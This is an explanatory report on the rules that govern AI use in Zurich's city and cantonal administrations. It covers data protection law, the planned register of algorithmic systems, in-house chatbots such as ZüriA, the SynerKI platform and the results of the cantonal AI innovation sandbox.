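# AI rules in Zurich's city and cantonal administrations, and the cantonal AI sandbox

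## The law that applies when a Zurich public office uses AI

The City of Zurich and the Canton of Zurich each regulate how their own offices use artificial intelligence (AI). The canton also runs the Innovation Sandbox for AI, where companies and public bodies test AI projects and clarify which law applies to them. Switzerland has no general AI act, so a Zurich office that wants to use a chatbot mainly follows older law, above all the cantonal Information and Data Protection Act (IDG, from its German name), and its own administration's internal rules, such as the City AI directive of August 2025.

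In Switzerland, the Confederation holds the powers that the Federal Constitution assigns to it, the 26 cantons keep the rest, and municipalities such as the City of Zurich govern themselves within limits that their canton sets. Dominika Blonski, the cantonal data protection commissioner (Datenschutzbeauftragte des Kantons Zürich), explained in her annual report, the *Tätigkeitsbericht 2023*, that the federal Data Protection Act covers federal bodies and private parties, while each canton legislates for its own public bodies. In Zurich those bodies include the cantonal administration, the municipalities, schools and the police. So the main law a city office must follow is an act of the cantonal parliament, even though the city has its own parliament.

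As an exception, a public body that competes in the market without exercising state authority follows the federal act by analogy. The commissioner's examples are the canton's bank, Zürcher Kantonalbank, and a restaurant run by a municipality. Even then, supervision stays in the canton. The city data protection office, which is separate from the cantonal commissioner, supervises the city's administration and applies the same IDG.

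### What the IDG requires of an AI project

The IDG now in force has no chapter on AI, but its rules apply to personal data regardless of the technology used. In 2025 the canton's executive, the Government Council (Regierungsrat), confirmed in reply to a list of questions that the IDG's safeguards for fundamental rights also apply to AI systems.

An office needs a legal basis to process any personal data. It may process ordinary personal data, such as a name and address, if the processing is suitable and necessary for a task that the law gives the office. To process special personal data, which include information on health and social assistance, it needs a sufficiently specific rule in a formal law, meaning an act of the legislature and not just an ordinance from the executive. The office must keep to the purpose for which it collected the data, unless a law allows another use.

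The office also has two procedural duties. Before it processes any data, it must write an impact assessment describing the project's risks for the people concerned. If the assessment reveals particular risks to their fundamental rights, the office must submit the project to its data protection authority for a pre-check (Vorabkontrolle).

In Blonski's view, an office cannot avoid the question of legal basis by asking people for their consent. She argues from the constitution that the state interferes with a fundamental right whenever it processes personal data, so it needs a legal basis and a public interest, and the interference must be proportionate. Her example is a public hospital, which cannot make treatment depend on patients agreeing to have their records stored in a cloud that breaches data protection rules, because health care has to be open to everyone. The US CLOUD Act obliges American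 companies to give the authorities access to customer data even when the data are stored abroad. Blonski holds that this conflicts with fundamental rights, and that an office cannot reduce the conflict to a compliance question by calculating that such access is unlikely. This is a supervisor's strict reading, and it matters a good deal for AI because so many of the tools come from American companies.

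Data protection is only part of the law that applies. In the same 2025 reply, the Government Council also pointed to procedural guarantees and the ban on discrimination. An AI system can violate that ban without leaking any data. *Datenschutzrecht für künstliche Intelligenz in der öffentlichen Verwaltung* (Glass, 2023), a legal study that uses the Canton of Zurich as its example, lists discriminatory bias among the classic training errors of learning systems, along with fitting the training data too loosely or too closely.

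### The commissioner's steps, applied to a social assistance file

In April 2025 the commissioner (Datenschutzbeauftragte des Kantons Zürich) published *Vorgehen beim Einsatz von KI bei öffentlichen Organen*, a three-page leaflet on using AI in public bodies that arranges these duties into steps for offices to follow. The leaflet is guidance, not a court's interpretation of the IDG, but an office that skips a step will probably have to return to it at the pre-check.

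When a caseworker in a municipal social services office uses a cloud-based language model to summarise a social assistance file, both the file and the summary contain personal data. The prompt (the instruction typed into the tool) or a database that the tool can search may contain them too. The provider may use the file to train its product. The caseworker's prompts also allow inferences about the caseworker, which can add up to a personality profile, a kind of special personal data. The commissioner notes that this can happen even with an anonymous login or no login.

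**Defining the use case.** Before choosing a tool, the office should settle what the tool is for, who will use it, at which points it needs personal data, whether special personal data or official secrets are involved, and whether the provider will train on what staff enter. The caseworker's plan raises nearly all of these questions. The office must then check the legal basis for each use case separately. Summarising a file to prepare a cut in benefits is arguably a different use from summarising it for a colleague who takes over the case, and more is at stake if the model leaves something out.

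The office already has a legal basis for keeping and reading the file, but it is unclear whether that basis also covers having an outside company's model process it. Because the file contains special personal data, the basis must be a sufficiently specific rule in a formal law, and the leaflet gives no test for how specific is enough. An office could reasonably argue that a summary is just another way of reading a file it is already allowed to read. A supervisor could reply that the legislature never considered this way of reading it. The office has to document its reasoning either way.

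Using a provider's cloud tool counts as outsourcing, and the office stays responsible. The office needs a written agreement that covers the points in the ordinance to the IDG, and the provider must meet the same standards of confidentiality, availability and integrity as the office. The provider may process client files only as the office itself may. That seems to rule out most training on those files, since a social services office has no statutory task of improving a company's product.

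The commissioner sets a low threshold for impact assessments of AI applications, requiring one whenever an office expects the application to process personal data. The caseworker's office expects this of its tool, so it must do an assessment. It then analyses how much protection the data need and records the organisational and technical measures in an information security and data protection concept, which it must keep up to date after the tool goes live.

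**Submitting the project.** If the assessment shows particular risks, the office submits the assessment, the security concept, its analysis of the legal basis and the draft contract with the provider for review. Because the contract is still a draft, the review takes place before the office has committed itself. The city data protection office reviews projects from offices of the City of Zurich.

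These rules only work if offices know them. Blonski reported that the inquiries she received in 2023 showed how little known data protection law still was, almost 30 years after it came into force. Her staff completed 60 audits that year, up from 24 in 2022, focusing on health and education. Even so, most offices are not audited in any given year and are left to ensure their own compliance.

### The revised IDG and its register of algorithms

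The cantonal parliament passed a complete revision of the 2007 IDG on 23 March 2026, by 153 votes to 24. The Government Council had started the revision in 2020 and sent its bill to parliament in July 2023. When the new act passed, it had no starting date because the implementing ordinances were still missing; datenrecht.ch, a Swiss site on data law, expected it to take effect in mid-2027. Until it does, the old IDG applies and the caseworker's office follows the steps above.

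The new act requires every public body to keep a public register of the algorithmic decision systems it uses that can affect fundamental rights. According to datenrecht.ch, the threshold is deliberately low, so a possible violation is enough, and the term "algorithmic decision systems" deliberately covers systems with fixed, hand-written rules as well as those that learn from data. In a sense, the register extends an existing duty under the Kanton Zürich's *Gesetz über die Information und den Datenschutz (IDG)* (2007), which already requires offices to publish a directory of their information holdings and what these are for.

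If the threshold for listing is low, the caseworker's summariser would probably have to be on the list, at least if staff use it to prepare decisions on benefits. The tool makes no decisions itself, but the Canton of Zurich has described algorithmic decision systems as ones that gather and analyse information and then develop or propose solutions, with an influence on human decisions that depends on the role they play. A summary that a caseworker reads in place of the file can strongly influence the caseworker's decision.

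An ordinance will set out the details. In April 2026 the Government Council authorised a consultation on three drafts (Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich, *Verordnung über die Information und den Datenschutz (Totalrevision)*, 2026). One of them deals only with who keeps the register and what its entries contain. It binds municipalities as well as the canton. The cantonal commissioner and the city's data protection commissioner both sat in the working group that wrote the drafts. The register's usefulness depends heavily on this ordinance, because a resident would learn very little from an entry that gives only a product name.

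Other changes make the law stricter for AI. datenrecht.ch reports that an office collecting people's data will have to tell them it may use algorithmic decision systems, and that people who ask for their data will have to be told whether AI has processed it. It also reports that every use of algorithmic decision systems will require a fundamental rights impact assessment, which an office can combine with the data protection assessment. Profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's key personal characteristics or likely development, will need a basis in a formal law.

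Two other changes loosen the requirements. Public bodies will be able to process special personal data in pilot trials for up to five years without a formal legal basis, if the Government Council or, in a municipality, the municipal executive approves. This could let the caseworker's office get past the hardest step. The new act also lets public bodies rely on consent, which Blonski had said had no place in the public sector. One version of the bill, from the Kanton Zürich, made consent valid only if the office had informed the person adequately, the person gave it freely and it covered a sufficiently specific use. Free consent is the difficult condition, because someone who depends on social assistance is not in a good position to refuse the office that pays it. Blonski's hospital example involves the same problem.

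The canton published a study on AI in the administration in 2021, before most of this drafting. It is unclear which of its recommendations became law. The Government Council still referred to it in 2025, but for guarantees that already applied, such as the ban on discrimination. In the introduction to its preliminary draft of the new IDG, the canton wrote that complex algorithmic decision systems were not yet widespread there, though wider use was quite conceivable. The register's origin in parliament is better documented. According to the ITSL (2024), a centre for technology law at the University of Zurich, parliament sent the executive a postulate, a formal request, for exactly such a list in April 2022, and a draft clause followed.

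### The federal plan and the AI Convention

Federal AI policy could add to these duties but has not yet done so. In November 2023 the Federal Council, Switzerland's executive government, commissioned an overview of ways to regulate AI. The Federal Office of Communications (BAKOM) set out a choice between continuing to regulate AI sector by sector and ratifying the AI Convention, with either minimal or more extensive implementation. The Convention is a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union (EU). In BAKOM's legal analysis, published with the overview, federal lawyers concluded that existing Swiss law applies fully to AI but would need amending if Switzerland ratified the Convention. Moving closer to the EU AI Act, which is much more detailed, would require sweeping legislation.

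In February 2025 the Federal Council decided to ratify the Convention and adapt existing laws instead of proposing a general AI act. Switzerland signed the Convention on 27 March 2025. That October the Federal Office of Justice sent a preparatory file, *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2025), to participants in a working day on how to implement it.

The consultation draft was due by the end of 2026 but has not appeared. On 28 October 2026 the Federal Council took note of an interim report, and the consultation is now set for spring 2027, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026). The general rules are to cover only areas that touch fundamental rights, such as data protection, transparency and non-discrimination. Any other amendments are to be made sector by sector as far as possible. The government also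 wants voluntary commitments and guidelines alongside the binding rules, which Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026) describes as a two-level plan. So far BAKOM has published only a survey of sectoral measures and a toolbox for associations and companies that want to write their own AI code of conduct, neither of which binds a Zurich office.

The Convention is aimed mainly at state bodies, so cantonal and municipal offices have more reason to watch it than most companies do. Their exact duties will depend on the draft and how it divides the work between the Confederation and the cantons. Zurich may have less to change than other cantons because its new IDG already provides for a register of algorithmic systems and a duty to inform people about them, which go some way towards meeting the Convention's transparency rules. *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI* (Bern University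 of Applied Sciences, 2026) advises administrations to start preparing early.

### The dispute over stricter rules

The canton's leadership wants to keep regulation light. Carmen Walker Späh, the canton's economics director and president of the Government Council, argued for this in a June 2026 interview, Netzwoche's *Warum Zürich für eine möglichst schlanke KI-Regulierung kämpft* (2026). She said that information and communication technology accounts for about 9 percent of the canton's value added and 8 percent of its jobs, and that AI is increasingly important to the sector. She warned that one-sided or excessive rules could slow innovation, deter investors and push companies and skilled people to more flexible places. But she did not reject all rules. For the training of AI models, for instance, she wants a solution that protects intellectual property and still lets the technology develop.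 She welcomed the Federal Council's lean approach in principle.

Critics see that approach as a way to delay protection. Swissinfo's *Can Switzerland steer a safe course to AI innovation?* described the federal strategy as one that promotes business and postpones rules to protect people. In Heimann's interview *«KI ist keine unaufhaltsame Naturgewalt»* ("AI is not an unstoppable force of nature"), Angela Müller, a prominent advocate of AI regulation, blamed the Swiss delay on intensive lobbying. The title reads almost like a reply to Walker Späh, who told Netzwoche that the AI revolution is coming either way and that she would rather help shape it than watch.

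The main demand on public offices in particular is transparency. Volz and Obrecht (2024), legal scholars at the universities of Zurich and Basel, found that politicians, civil society groups and researchers all want people to be able to learn which authority uses such systems and for what. Blonski backed the register in her 2023 report and welcomed the revision in principle. She justified strict data protection on the grounds that offices need trust to do their work.

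The two sides disagree less about public offices than their rhetoric suggests. Walker Späh's main argument is about companies that can move to a more flexible location. A social services office cannot move, and its clients cannot take their files to a competitor, so the argument has little force against duties on the administration. Her own government seems to accept this, since the Government Council had sent the register ordinance out for consultation two months before she gave the interview.

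## Rules for staff and AI systems in the city and cantonal administrations

The IDG does not specify whether employees may use ChatGPT at work, or for which tasks. The city and the canton have each written their own rules on this. Both are also building AI tools in-house, which gives staff less reason to use commercial ones.

### The City AI directive

The City Council, the city's executive, adopted the AI directive (KI-Richtlinie) on 20 August 2025 as decision no. 2025-2281. The city's data protection office (Datenschutzstelle der Stadt Zürich) wrote it with the IT department (OIZ) and the city's legal counsel. The office describes the directive in its annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht der Datenschutzstelle 2025*, so this description comes from one of the drafters.

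The directive governs generative AI tools from providers outside the administration, such as ChatGPT. It binds everyone in the city administration who uses such a tool, potentially all of its roughly 36,000 employees. The office's account covers only the directive's scope and binding force, not what staff may enter, what they must check before relying on an answer, or when they must disclose AI use. The IDG's limits on passing client files to outside companies apply in any case.

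On this description, the directive is narrower than its name. It does not cover systems that the city runs itself, or software that sorts and predicts without generating anything. The city data protection office considers some uses of such software promising, such as forecasting demand for social services. For these uses, offices have to rely on the IDG and the city's information security and data protection process (ISDS). Every AI project must go through the ISDS process, which includes the impact assessment and any pre-check.

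The office regards external tools as difficult even with the directive in force. City staff often handle data on health, social benefits, criminal proceedings or taxes, and once someone enters such data into an outside system, the city cannot control where the provider stores them or what it does with them. Deleting the names first does not reliably solve this, and the office warns that effective anonymisation is often much harder than people realise. A social assistance file without names can still identify a family by an illness, the children's ages and a neighbourhood.

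### ZüriA, the city's own assistant

In 2025, partly because of these risks, OIZ launched ZüriA, a chatbot that uses open-source language models and runs in the city's own data centres. Unlike prompts to ChatGPT, which go to a company's servers, employees' prompts to ZüriA stay in those data centres, so no outside provider could keep the text or train on it.

At the end of 2025 the city data protection office completed a pre-check of ZüriA's basic version and found that it met high data protection requirements. The endorsement is fairly strong, since the office did not help build the tool and criticized other city projects in the same report, but it covers only the basic version. If OIZ connected ZüriA to a database of case files, the tool would process more sensitive data for a different purpose, and the office would presumably have to check it again.

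A data protection review also leaves other questions open, such as whether a summary kept in the city's data centre omits a fact important to a client. Secure hosting does not provide the legal basis that the IDG requires either. The data protection office holds that a human employee must make the final judgement, and that residents must be able to understand why the city reached a decision.

### The dispute over Microsoft 365

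Ordinary office software has caused more trouble over who can read the city's data. The city administration uses Microsoft 365, which Microsoft now offers only in the cloud. OIZ cleared the Microsoft 365 cloud in 2022, following a City Council decision, on the assumption that offices could in principle store special personal data there too.

The city data protection office came to doubt that assumption as the technology and the politics changed. It also saw more and more departments considering the M365 cloud for sensitive data from their specialist applications, which it finds hard to reconcile with the constitutional right to privacy. Privatim, the association of Swiss data protection commissioners, has raised the same problem. At the end of 2024 the office set out its concerns to OIZ in detail. OIZ reassessed the risks and in spring 2025 declared a moratorium that bars offices from moving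 special personal data into certain M365 cloud applications.

OIZ plans to solve the problem by encrypting the city's data and managing the keys itself, so that Microsoft would store data it could not read. This would also limit the effect of the US CLOUD Act, because Microsoft could not hand over the data in readable form. In autumn 2025 the data protection office demanded an external audit of the design. The auditors finished at the end of the year and concluded that the planned encryption was basically suitable for protecting the data, especially their confidentiality and integrity, but that some risks would remain.

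The office then took the matter to the full City Council, arguing that the decision to accept those risks was too far-reaching to leave to anyone else. It wants the council to adopt binding rules on how offices may use the encryption and the M365 cloud. It also wants a workable exit strategy, because the city depends heavily on Microsoft and encryption does not reduce that dependence.

The outcome will also affect AI, because Microsoft builds its AI assistant, Copilot, into the same applications. If the encryption really keeps Microsoft from reading a file, a Copilot running on Microsoft's servers presumably cannot work on it either. The city may then have to choose between encrypting its most sensitive data and using Copilot on it.

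### How far city offices follow the rules

Apart from ZüriA, offices submitted only a few AI projects for pre-check in 2025. Only projects with particular risks need one, so the low number does not by itself show that offices skipped the check. But the city data protection office several times learned of critical AI projects from media reports or the city's intranet, and had to demand that those responsible register them afterwards. It does not say how many projects this involved, so the share that bypassed it is unknown. It may also have missed projects that neither the press nor the intranet mentioned.

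A pre-check is less useful if it comes late, because a project's design and contract may already be fixed by the time the project appears on the intranet.

The office says this is because departments and project leaders regularly underestimate the risks of AI, and some do not realise that the ISDS process is also binding for AI projects. Its staff and the city's information security unit had already explained the process in June 2025 at an OIZ event with more than 500 participants. The office now expects to have to expand its advice and controls, with more spot checks on AI projects.

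The office also recommends that the administration forgo high-risk AI systems, such as face recognition in public space, where it cannot sufficiently control the legal or ethical risks, because protecting the population comes before any gain in efficiency. A heading beside the passage rules out high-risk systems in the administration altogether, but under the condition in the text, a department could argue that it has its system under control. This is only a supervisor's recommendation, and the City AI directive, as the office describes it, would not stop a department from buying face recognition, because face recognition is not a generative tool.

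The number of AI projects will probably grow. In November 2026 the City Council adopted the city's first data strategy, which promotes AI for data analysis. The strategy also sets up a city-wide data catalogue that names who is responsible for which data, according to Netzwoche's *Stadt Zürich verabschiedet Datenstrategie* (2026). Offices are to reuse existing data instead of collecting them again, after a legal check of the new use. That check could reveal AI projects earlier than the intranet does.

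### The canton's rules for its staff

The canton regulated ChatGPT two years before the city did, though less formally. In August 2023, its Finance Directorate and State Chancellery issued a leaflet on online AI generators, the *Merkblatt zur Nutzung von Online-KI-Generatoren*. It deals mainly with text generators that the canton does not control, but staff can also apply it to images and program code. The Government Council (Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich) explained the leaflet's effect in *Anfrage (KI in der kantonalen Verwaltung)* (2025), a reply to three members of the cantonal parliament. Staff may use commercial AI tools, but only with public data. This excludes social assistance files, as well as unpublished policy papers that contain no personal data.

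The leaflet supplements rules that apply to all technology. The Council has issued information security guidelines for the cantonal administration, partly to prevent misuse of data and unauthorised access. Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich's *Anfrage (Risiken der Künstlichen Intelligenz im Kanton Zürich)* (2025) mentions these guidelines. In it, the Council also rejected a separate supervisory authority for AI because existing bodies had so far proved sufficient. For ethical questions, offices can use an assessment method from the canton's 2021 study, which tests a project against principles such as fairness and the avoidance of harm and records how the office dealt with any problems. The member of parliament who submitted the questions to the Council declared that AI had generated all of them. The Council said it had written its answers without AI because political communication would be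 hollowed out if public bodies exchanged only machine-written text.

This light approach is deliberate. In lecture slides from May 2024, the Staatskanzlei des Kantons Zürich (2024) considered existing law basically sufficient and saw no need for comprehensive cantonal AI rules. It preferred selective amendments, such as the register of algorithmic systems, and careful case-by-case checks of whether the tool is the canton's own, whether it processes personal data and whether official secrets are involved.

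The canton knows little about whether staff follow the leaflet. In December 2025 the Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich assumed that many employees were using commercial tools for tasks such as brainstorming or research, but found it hard to estimate how many. It was still exploring technical ways to check whether they complied with data protection rules. An estimated 2,500 or more employees had received training through an online course, webinars and other formats. The canton collected feedback on the training only in some cases, for example through a form at the end of an online talk. Such feedback can hardly show whether staff have stopped pasting internal documents into chatbots.

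It still had few official AI tools at that point. The state archive used handwriting recognition and semantic search on historical documents, the statistics office used an application called PlausiApp to check election and referendum results for plausibility, and the unemployment fund had a tool for checking its own calculations of insured earnings. The statistics office had also led about 15 successful trials for other offices, and roughly as many were still under way. In the first half of 2025, around 100 employees tested Microsoft's Copilot. The Council called the pilot a success but had not decided whether to introduce Copilot.

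### SynerKI and the canton's AI platform

Some members of the cantonal parliament found this slow. In a 2025 question published by the Kanton Zürich, they asked why one AI application was still "in development" in Zurich when another canton had already rolled it out. On 1 July 2026 the Government Council (Regierungsrat) approved SynerKI, a project to coordinate the canton's AI work and move its trial tools into regular use. The council set out the plan in *Künstliche Intelligenz (Projekt SynerKI …)* (2026).

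Until then, various offices had started AI projects without consistent coordination. Under SynerKI, a coordination office in the State Chancellery is responsible for standards and guidelines, keeps a list of AI uses across the administration and runs the canton's register of algorithmic decision systems. The cantonal IT office operates the technology, the statistics office runs trials and advises on ethics, and the personnel office handles training. The directorates (the canton's ministries) and the cantonal police send representatives to an expert group. About 30 volunteers are to be trained as "AI enablers" who help colleagues in their own offices.

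The technical core is a service platform that the IT office is to run. It will provide AI assistants for all employees, specialised applications for individual offices, reusable software components and a secure test environment. The leaflet forbids staff to use commercial AI tools with data that need protection, but the canton wants them to be able to use AI with such data on the platform. Cloud services may supplement the platform where they are useful, lawful and compatible with the canton's digital sovereignty (its control over its own systems and data).

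The first two tools for all staff are TranscriboZH, which transcribes recordings, and KlartextZH, which simplifies texts. About 1,000 employees were already testing them. The statistics office has also released a self-hosted chatbot much like ZüriA, which can read uploaded documents. *Local AI Chat* (opensource.admin.ch, 2026) lists it as stable software under a free licence, but the SynerKI decision does not include it among the tools for all staff.

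The State Chancellery's digital administration division will analyse the legal basis for each shared tool centrally. This could save offices a good deal of work, but each office must still check its own use. For example, a legal basis for transcribing a staff meeting may not cover transcribing an interview with a benefits claimant.

The first stage, in 2026, covers building the platform and opening the two tools to all employees. The second stage, regular operation, starts in 2027. At the end of August 2026, the canton was still building the platform and recruiting its team leader, according to Netzwoche's *Kanton Zürich sucht Führungsperson mit KI-Erfahrung* (2026).

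The canton will spend more than the published costs, which leave out its own staff. Netzwoche's *Kanton Zürich treibt KI-Einsatz in der Verwaltung voran* (2026) reported a one-time cost of 2.76 million francs and 3.87 million a year. The Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich also created 24.5 new posts, which will cost about 4.29 million francs a year from 2027, so the yearly total is closer to 8.2 million. It classed the spending as tied expenditure, which it can approve itself, arguing that the administration now has to use AI to carry out its legal duties efficiently.

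From 2027 the plan assigns only 0.8 of 27.9 posts, and 50,000 francs a year, to developing standards and guidelines. Writing rules costs much less than running servers, so the small share does not prove neglect. But the work planned for 2026 is modest too. The canton is to take stock of its existing standards and revise the 2023 leaflet. Parliament wants more, and in February 2026 it referred a postulate to the Council that calls for a governance framework for AI in the canton. The Council regards SynerKI as groundwork for its answer.

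Under the Council's plan for measuring success, project managers report every quarter and assess the implementation twice a year, and the canton measures its "AI maturity" about once a year to see whether it is rising. The plan includes no measure of whether staff follow the data protection rules, the point on which the Council had no good answer in December 2025.

### The cloud strategy and cooperation with other cantons

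In November 2026 the Government Council also adopted a cloud strategy. According to Inside IT's *Zürich definiert Cloud-Strategie* (2026), it aims to strengthen control over the cloud services the administration uses and to set uniform legal and security conditions for using them. Copilot and any cloud services that supplement the platform will have to meet those conditions. The strategy addresses much the same problem that the city's data protection office had raised with the City Council a year earlier.

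In 2026 the Council approved joining an agreement on AI cooperation among seven eastern Swiss cantons (Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich, 2026). The Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich (2026) stresses that the canton's internal data governance scheme creates no new legal framework and only spells out the responsibilities that offices already have.

### City and canton compared

The city has a firmer rule than the canton and was quicker to give its staff an in-house chatbot, ZüriA. City employees can use it for confidential texts if their office has a legal basis for doing so. In the canton, staff outside the test groups had few official tools as of December 2025, and the leaflet allows only public data in commercial tools. Staff find it harder to follow a ban when they have no permitted alternative, so the canton has good reason to hurry with its platform.

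The canton has planned the organisation more thoroughly than the city. Its coordination office is to keep a list of AI uses across the administration, whereas the city's data protection office has learned of some projects only through the press. The list will include only what offices report, and the canton's offices may be no more forthcoming than the city's. The coordination office also has a mixed role, since it both promotes AI and writes the standards for it. The cantonal data protection commissioner remains responsible for independent supervision.

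More is known about lapses in the city's offices than in the canton's, but that doesn't mean the city's offices are more careless. The evidence on the city comes from a supervisor that reports to the city parliament, while most of the evidence on the canton comes from the government that runs the projects. Once the new IDG takes effect, the register of algorithmic systems will cover both administrations. If an office forgets to register a project with its supervisor today, the problem is internal. In future, the project may also be missing from the public register, where journalists and residents can notice the gap.

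## How the cantonal AI sandbox works

The canton's Office for Economy, which promotes Zurich as a business location, runs the Innovation Sandbox for AI. Start-ups, larger companies and research institutes can use it to try out an AI system with a public body, whereas SynerKI builds tools for the canton's own staff. Participants get legal guidance, help finding a public partner to test with and, where possible, data from that partner. They do not get money or an exemption from the law.

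The Canton of Zurich's web page *Innovation Sandbox for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* compares this model with two simpler ones: regulatory sandboxes, which advise companies on the rules but give them no data, and open data sandboxes, which only provide data. For a start-up whose software finds free parking spaces in camera images, an open data sandbox could provide images, and a regulatory sandbox could explain how data protection law treats the cameras. Zurich's team does both and also looks for a town that will install the cameras. It has no central technical infrastructure and arranges data separately for each project.

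The sandbox was set up to work within existing law, although regulators often use the word "sandbox" for a trial outside the normal rules. When the founders drew up their plans in 2021, they had no legal instrument for such trials. The Canton of Zurich's *Play & Learn*, the final report on the first round, explains that they lacked both experimentation clauses, which let an authority suspend or adapt certain rules for a test, and no-action letters, in which a regulator promises not to take measures against a project. Waiting for new legislation would have delayed the programme, so they went ahead without it and opened the first call five months after the formal launch. The Digital Society Initiative of the University of Zurich announced that call in *Innovation Sandbox for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2022).

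The Office for Economy does not supervise AI, and the Canton of Zurich acknowledges that the sandbox's results are not definitive decisions by a competent authority. A company could therefore follow the sandbox's legal guidance and later find that a data protection authority interprets the law differently. The team reduces this risk by involving supervisory authorities early. A public office that joins a project must still meet all its duties under the IDG, including the impact assessment and any pre-check.

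### From online form to published report

An applicant must be based in Switzerland, bring its own AI technology and staff, agree to share what it learns and submit only one project. The online form asks for little more than a rough description. Sandbox teams abroad had told the canton that their own strict requirements kept applicants away. Since the second round, the canton's team has also talked to interested organisations before they apply.

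Each applicant then has a 30-minute interview about its motivation and expertise. The canton considers these interviews essential because a written application does not show well enough how mature a project is or whether the applicant can carry it out.

The steering committee rates each project on ten criteria, from "very low" to "very high", and gives all ten equal weight. According to the Canton of Zurich's *Selection Criteria for AI Projects in the Innovation Sandbox for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the criteria include readiness for testing, the potential to build regulatory know-how, social value, relevance to the administration and whether the project needs the sandbox. Access to data and political sensitivity fall under a single criterion, non-technical feasibility. Because the criteria count equally, a project can rank high overall even if nobody has yet agreed to supply its data.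 The committee and the project team draw up a shortlist from the ratings and discuss it in depth.

The committee has eight member institutions, but *Build & Share*, the Canton of Zurich's final report on the second round, gives two different lists. Six institutions appear on both: the economic offices of the cantons of Zurich and Schwyz, Zurich's statistics office and digital administration division, the ETH AI Center, and the entrepreneurship programme of the university of applied sciences ZHAW. One list adds the Zurich Metropolitan Area Association and the ITSL, and the other adds the Digital Society Initiative and the industry association swissICT. Neither includes a data protection authority or a civil society group.

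The committee also overlaps with the team that does the work. A lawyer from the ITSL is the sandbox's regulatory expert, and a data scientist from the statistics office covers the technical side. This gives the projects ready access to expertise, but it also means some of the people best placed to evaluate the sandbox have helped to run it.

The team settles the details of a project and looks for a test partner, such as a municipality, a hospital or a school, only after the project has been selected. It brings in supervisory authorities for feedback, and outside lawyers or technology firms when a project needs them. Most projects in the second round took 9 to 12 months. Some in the first round took a year and a half, partly because a town's executive had to approve the town's part in the usual way.

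Participants pay their own staff. The canton argues that paying participants could attract organisations for the wrong reasons, since the sandbox's purpose is to produce knowledge. The sandbox's budget covers additional costs such as hardware, legal opinions and outside technology providers, so test partners pay little or nothing. In the first two rounds, the Office for Economy provided the sandbox's staff, and the Metropolitan Area Association, which spans eight cantons, funded its budget.

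The association's funding ran until mid-2026, according to the Canton of Zurich's *About the Innovation Sandbox*. The Office for Economy is continuing the programme from 2026 to 2029 under a Government Council decision to strengthen Zurich as an AI location. The decision also covers support for AI start-ups, help for small and medium-sized companies that want to adopt AI, and a public dialogue on AI.

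The partners agree early on how to treat intellectual property. A company keeps the algorithms, models and training data it brings in, and the sandbox does not disclose them. Jointly developed results that give nobody a competitive advantage, such as methods, legal classifications and some prototypes, are meant for publication. The team publishes a report on each project in German and English.

All participants must approve what the sandbox publishes. Few companies would take part without this rule, but it lets each of them hold back unflattering results. The published reports are therefore better evidence of what worked than of how often things went wrong.

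### The three rounds

| Round | Applications | Projects begun | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2024 | 21 | 7 | 5 completed |
| 2024–2026 | 24 | 8 | 5 completed |
| Since 2026 | 57 | 8 | under way since September 2026 |

The sandbox started work on one in three applications in the first two rounds and accepted one in seven in the third. Most of the 45 early applications came from start-ups, and only one came from finance, although finance is a large industry in Zurich. The canton suspects that financial technology firms already have the data and legal expertise they need. For the second round, the team sought health projects through a partner, the digital health center in Bülach, and received four, of which it completed two.

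The first round dealt mainly with computer vision (software that interprets images), and the second mostly with generative AI. Several projects in the third round concern how much of a professional's work a machine should take over.

One of them is about AI agents, programs that carry out several steps of a task on their own. When someone applies for a public service, they could review the documents, check eligibility and legal requirements, coordinate work between separate systems and write a recommendation for the caseworker. The team will test this on one administrative process and examine where human judgement must remain. It also wants to contribute to a reference architecture, a design other offices could follow to build lawful and auditable agents. An agent that recommends whether to grant a benefit would very probably have to appear in the new IDG's register, since it influences the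 decision more directly than a tool that summarises a file.

Another project examines live translation of speech in public offices, policing, schools and health care. It covers when staff may and should use such systems, how reliable the systems must be, and how they change contact between staff and the public. The first round included machine translation of written texts, which a professional can correct before anyone relies on them, but in a live conversation the other person may have answered before anyone notices a mistake.

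The third project on the administration's own working methods uses "Spark", an open-source AI system, as a case study. The team wants to find out what technical, organisational and legal requirements come with using it, and how far an office can meet them. It will also study how employees can work with AI agents every day and supervise them. The canton will face much the same questions with the SynerKI platform.

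The other five projects cover:

- robots with cameras, microphones and other sensors in public spaces
- AI support for weighing competing interests in spatial planning
- easier access to legal information
- less paperwork and planning for staff who provide care outside hospitals
- AI avatars that inform patients before a medical decision.

The robot project is sensitive given the city data protection office's advice on face recognition in public space. The canton's project is meant to identify suitable uses and their data protection conditions, and to turn these into a guideline.

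### Dropped projects and missing partners

The sandbox dropped three of the eight projects it began in the second round, all by mutual agreement. They were a platform for preparing for upper secondary school entrance exams, chatbots for highly regulated fields, and the detection of deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video) in identity fraud. For two of them, the team found no partner for a practical test. The other project was too much of a research exercise and needed a financial contribution that did not fit the sandbox's aims.

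The first round had similar problems. A global technology firm was supposed to share data for a project on CO2 emissions but lacked the staff, and an administrative office agreed to test a search tool for legal documents but then withdrew. Some completed projects also struggled. The team needed months to reach primary schools for an education project, lost its municipal partner for a bridge sensor project before a railway company took its place, and never found a test site for inspection robots. Seven of the fifteen projects begun in the two rounds lost a partner, failed to find one or waited months for one.

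The sandbox's main selling point is that it puts projects into practice and does not merely review them. In its press release *KI-Sandbox* (2026), the Canton of Zurich announced that it had tested five AI applications under real conditions in the second round, but its final report lists only three. The other two, inspection robots and a tool for medical documentation, became legal analyses because the conditions for a practical test were missing. Such analyses can still be useful, but they weaken the selling point because a regulatory sandbox could also have produced them.

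The Canton of Zurich says that even the dropped projects were useful because they put companies in touch with authorities and possible users. The founder of GoGymi, an education start-up whose project did not go ahead, agrees and credits the sandbox with speeding up a study of AI in education. This is one favourable account in the canton's own report, so it is weak evidence about the other two dropped projects.

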